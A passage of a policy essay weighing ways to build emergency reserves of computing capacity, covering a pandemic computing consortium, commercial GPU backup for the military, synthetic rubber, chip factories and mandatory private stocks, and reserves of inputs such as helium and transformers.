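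The consortium had a working system within a week, mainly because it borrowed the National Science Foundation's process for reviewing proposals. It reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, including work on the structure of the virus, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies. The council doesn't show how much sooner any treatment arrived as a result, but it acknowledges that earlier contact with the National Institutes of Health and the emergency agencies would have made the work more useful to patients.

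Diverting the machines delayed research projects in other fields and gave extra work to the staff who ran the computers. The consortium also had no formal agreements with its members, so it could support only open research with publishable results. That excluded most work on patient care, cybersecurity and defence.

The council's blueprint was meant to fix these faults before the next emergency. It cites the air fleet as a model and proposes signing up owners of computers, data and software in advance. A small programme office would write the criteria for activating the reserve and run at least one exercise a year. In a crisis, the office would propose activation and a separate federal body would approve it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, told the council that members should not be able to refuse to provide what they had pledged when an emergency required it. It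 also pointed out that the emergency might disable the pledged machines.

The office and its software would cost $4 million a year. The larger expense would be extra capacity, which the council put at 20% of an agency's spending on computing. Agencies would use the extra machines in normal times and give up a much larger share of their total capacity in an emergency. An agency with 10,000 accelerators, for example, would get 2,000 more. If it then had to surrender 5,000, it would keep 7,000, or 70% of its original number instead of half. This is a sensible way to limit the harm to ordinary users without keeping chips idle.

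The council lists cybersecurity among the most important uses of the reserve, but it would ask users to plan to release their data and code to the public. Engineers looking for flaws in the power grid's software could not do that safely.

The blueprint ends with plans for a working group and some public events. In the five years since, the government doesn't appear to have opened the programme office or signed up members. Few people seem to have been pressing for it, as the government's request for comments drew seven responses, one of them from the consortium's own executive committee. Agencies would also have had to fund the extra capacity in ordinary years, when they would probably have got little credit for it.

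### The argument against stockpiling chips

Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also discussed the air fleet in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, an op-ed published in The Hill on 7 April 2026, seven weeks before Lehane's letter. Carroll (2026) writes that the military needs to retrain its models quickly as a war changes, which can take thousands of GPUs. The Pentagon could fill its classified data centres with enough chips for such a surge, but she thinks the chips would sit idle between crises, leave fewer for commercial buyers, and perhaps still be too few against China.

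Her alternative is to run classified work on commercial GPUs under emergency conditions that officials define beforehand. Software would control access to the data and ensure that none was left behind. Google already protects sensitive but unclassified government information in this way. Current rules don't allow this for classified work, so she wants research on the security problem now, and contracts for private data centres modelled on the air fleet's contracts for aircraft.

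She is clearly right about cost. An idle chip is worth holding only if the yearly chance of an emergency is high, whereas the commercial machines exist anyway. The weak point is security. She acknowledges that software controls are not foolproof, and they would have to work during a war with China, when Chinese intelligence would try hardest to get into those data centres, with the help of AI models that find flaws in software. Defenders can use such models too, but an official who had to approve the change in wartime would have little time to check.

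A compromise would be for cloud companies to build some data-centre halls to the classified standard and rent them in peacetime to defence contractors whose staff already have clearances. Those users would be easier to displace than the public, and nobody would need to rewrite the security rules during a crisis. The government would have to pay the extra cost of building to that standard. In a Taiwan blockade, Carroll's plan would open a far larger pool of existing chips to the military, but the pool would still shrink every year.

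### Plants built or paid for in advance

Only new production can replace lost imports indefinitely. The best American example is rubber. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about nine-tenths of the US supply of natural rubber in early 1942. The government paid for synthetic rubber plants, had companies run them, and got the companies to share their patents. Synthetic rubber output rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 756,042 in 1945.

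The programme took about two years to reach large quantities. Until then the country used its existing stocks of natural rubber, and it rationed tyres and petrol and cut speed limits to make them last. It needed the stock to cover the time before the factories were producing enough, and it needed the factories because the stock would have run out.

Chip factories would be a much harder case. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the plants could use American oil and alcohol. A factory for advanced chips takes at least as long to build and depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company. The government also could not keep one closed until it was needed, as it might an old zinc mine, because the engineers would leave and the factory would lose value while idle. Each of TSMC's Arizona factories costs roughly $27 billion. If an idle one lost its value over ten years,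 it would cost $2.7 billion a year before any staff, three times what the whole National Defense Stockpile was worth in 2023.

A working factory can serve as standby capacity if its owner agrees to change what it makes. The same production process can often make phone processors and accelerators, so a chipmaker in Arizona could promise to switch from phone processors to accelerators in an emergency. Finished wafers would take roughly three months or more, and the chips would still need packaging and fast memory. The promise would therefore provide no new chips in the first months of a blockade, but during a long one it would provide a small number, perhaps enough for defence work.

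Paying for output can lose the government money, as it did during the Korean War. It encouraged companies to open mines and smelters by promising to buy what they couldn't sell elsewhere. By 1959, materials that had cost the government $1.4 billion under these contracts were worth only $0.8 billion. The $0.6 billion loss (43%) paid for extra capacity, some of which private demand would have created anyway. Aluminium smelting, for example, grew for the rest of the decade.

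If the government had bought $1.4 billion of accelerators on such terms and they had lost 30% of their value each year, they would have been worth about $80 million after eight years. A guarantee for chipmakers would therefore work better if it paid to keep the factory ready, as the air fleet's contracts do for aircraft, and left the chips for other customers to buy.

### Stocks that companies must hold

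Switzerland and Finland make private firms keep part of the national reserve. Swiss importers must hold about four and a half months' supply of petrol, diesel and heating oil, and three or four months' supply of several staple foods. The companies own the goods. Federal guarantees lower their borrowing costs, and an import levy, ultimately paid by consumers, covers most of their other costs. Finland has similar obligations for importers of fuels and medicines, and a state agency also holds stocks.

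Under this arrangement, ordinary sales rotate the stock, because a company sells its oldest petrol every week and replaces it with new. The stocks have also been easy to use. When low water on the Rhine held up barges in the autumn of 2018, the Swiss government let importers draw on their fuel and refill later, without having to determine that the country was at war.

The rule would suit accelerators better than a government warehouse would. A cloud company with a million accelerators that had to keep 5% more in reserve would need 50,000 spares, worth $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. Interest, storage and loss of value, at 35% of that a year, would come to $525 million, or about six cents per hour of use for each working accelerator. That is roughly 2% of October's H100 rent. The company would install its oldest spares as working accelerators failed and buy new spares to replace them, so the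 reserve would age no faster than the fleet.

Like the Swiss fuel stocks, this would mostly protect the status quo. In a blockade the spares would replace about a year's failures, at the 5% rate assumed earlier, but would not help meet growing demand. The rule would also have been badly timed in 2026, when keeping 50,000 accelerators idle at each large company would have left 50,000 fewer for its customers. Regulators could let companies run the spares on work that can stop at short notice, but then the spares would no longer be fresh replacements, and the rule would amount to a priority right.

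### Reserves of inputs

If finished chips age too fast to store, a government might store what goes into them and into data centres. OpenAI had materials such as copper, aluminium and processed rare earths in mind when it asked the White House for a reserve in October 2025. Taiwanese chipmakers asked for stocks of helium and gas in 2026, after the war with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Some inputs do keep much better than accelerators, but others keep worse:

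| Input | How long it keeps | What else the reserve would need |
|---|---|---|
| Copper and aluminium | Decades | Factories to make cables, transformers and cooling equipment |
| Processed rare earths | Years to decades | Magnet makers |
| Helium gas underground | Decades | Plants to purify and liquefy it, and special containers |
| Liquid helium | About six weeks | A chip factory nearby |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers | Often less than a year | The particular process it was made for |
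| Large transformers | Decades | A site with the right voltage |

Helium shows why the form of a reserve matters. The gas kept for decades in underground storage in Texas, but chip factories cool wafers with helium delivered as a very cold liquid. RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that chipmakers can hold only about six weeks' supply before it warms too far to use. Roughly 200 special containers were stranded near the strait when the war began, and spot prices rose by 40 to 100%. The piece is a commentary that argues for urgency, and TSMC's production lines were still full in May, so the shortage evidently hadn't stopped production there. Stored gas would have helped only with enough spare liquefaction capacity and enough containers to move it.

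Whether a slow-ageing input is worth storing also depends on how much its value would rise in an emergency. The break-even chance of 2.5% a year for metal was based on its value tripling. A blockade of Taiwan would be unlikely to triple the value of copper, since the United States gets most of its copper from its own mines and from the rest of the Americas. If the value rose by only 20%, the break-even chance would be 25% a year, higher than the 15% for an idle chip. OpenAI's reserve might lower the cost of building data centres, which is a reason for OpenAI to want it, but a stock for that purpose would be a buffer stock.

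Transformers are a better candidate. They can take two years or more to arrive, and a data centre can't run its accelerators without them. A store of common types would help after sabotage of the power supply, and later generations of chips could use them too. It would not relieve a chip shortage if Taiwan's factories stopped.

Stocks held in Taiwan would do more for the supply of chips. Extra helium would have been good insurance against the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, when the factories were intact and ships could reach the island by other routes. In a blockade, however, Taiwan's gas-fired power stations would run short of fuel about a month before the chipmakers used up their six weeks of helium, because the island generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported liquefied natural gas and has usually kept only about 11 days' supply. The government could ration electricity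 to keep the factories going for longer, but the blockade would also stop ships from carrying away the finished chips.
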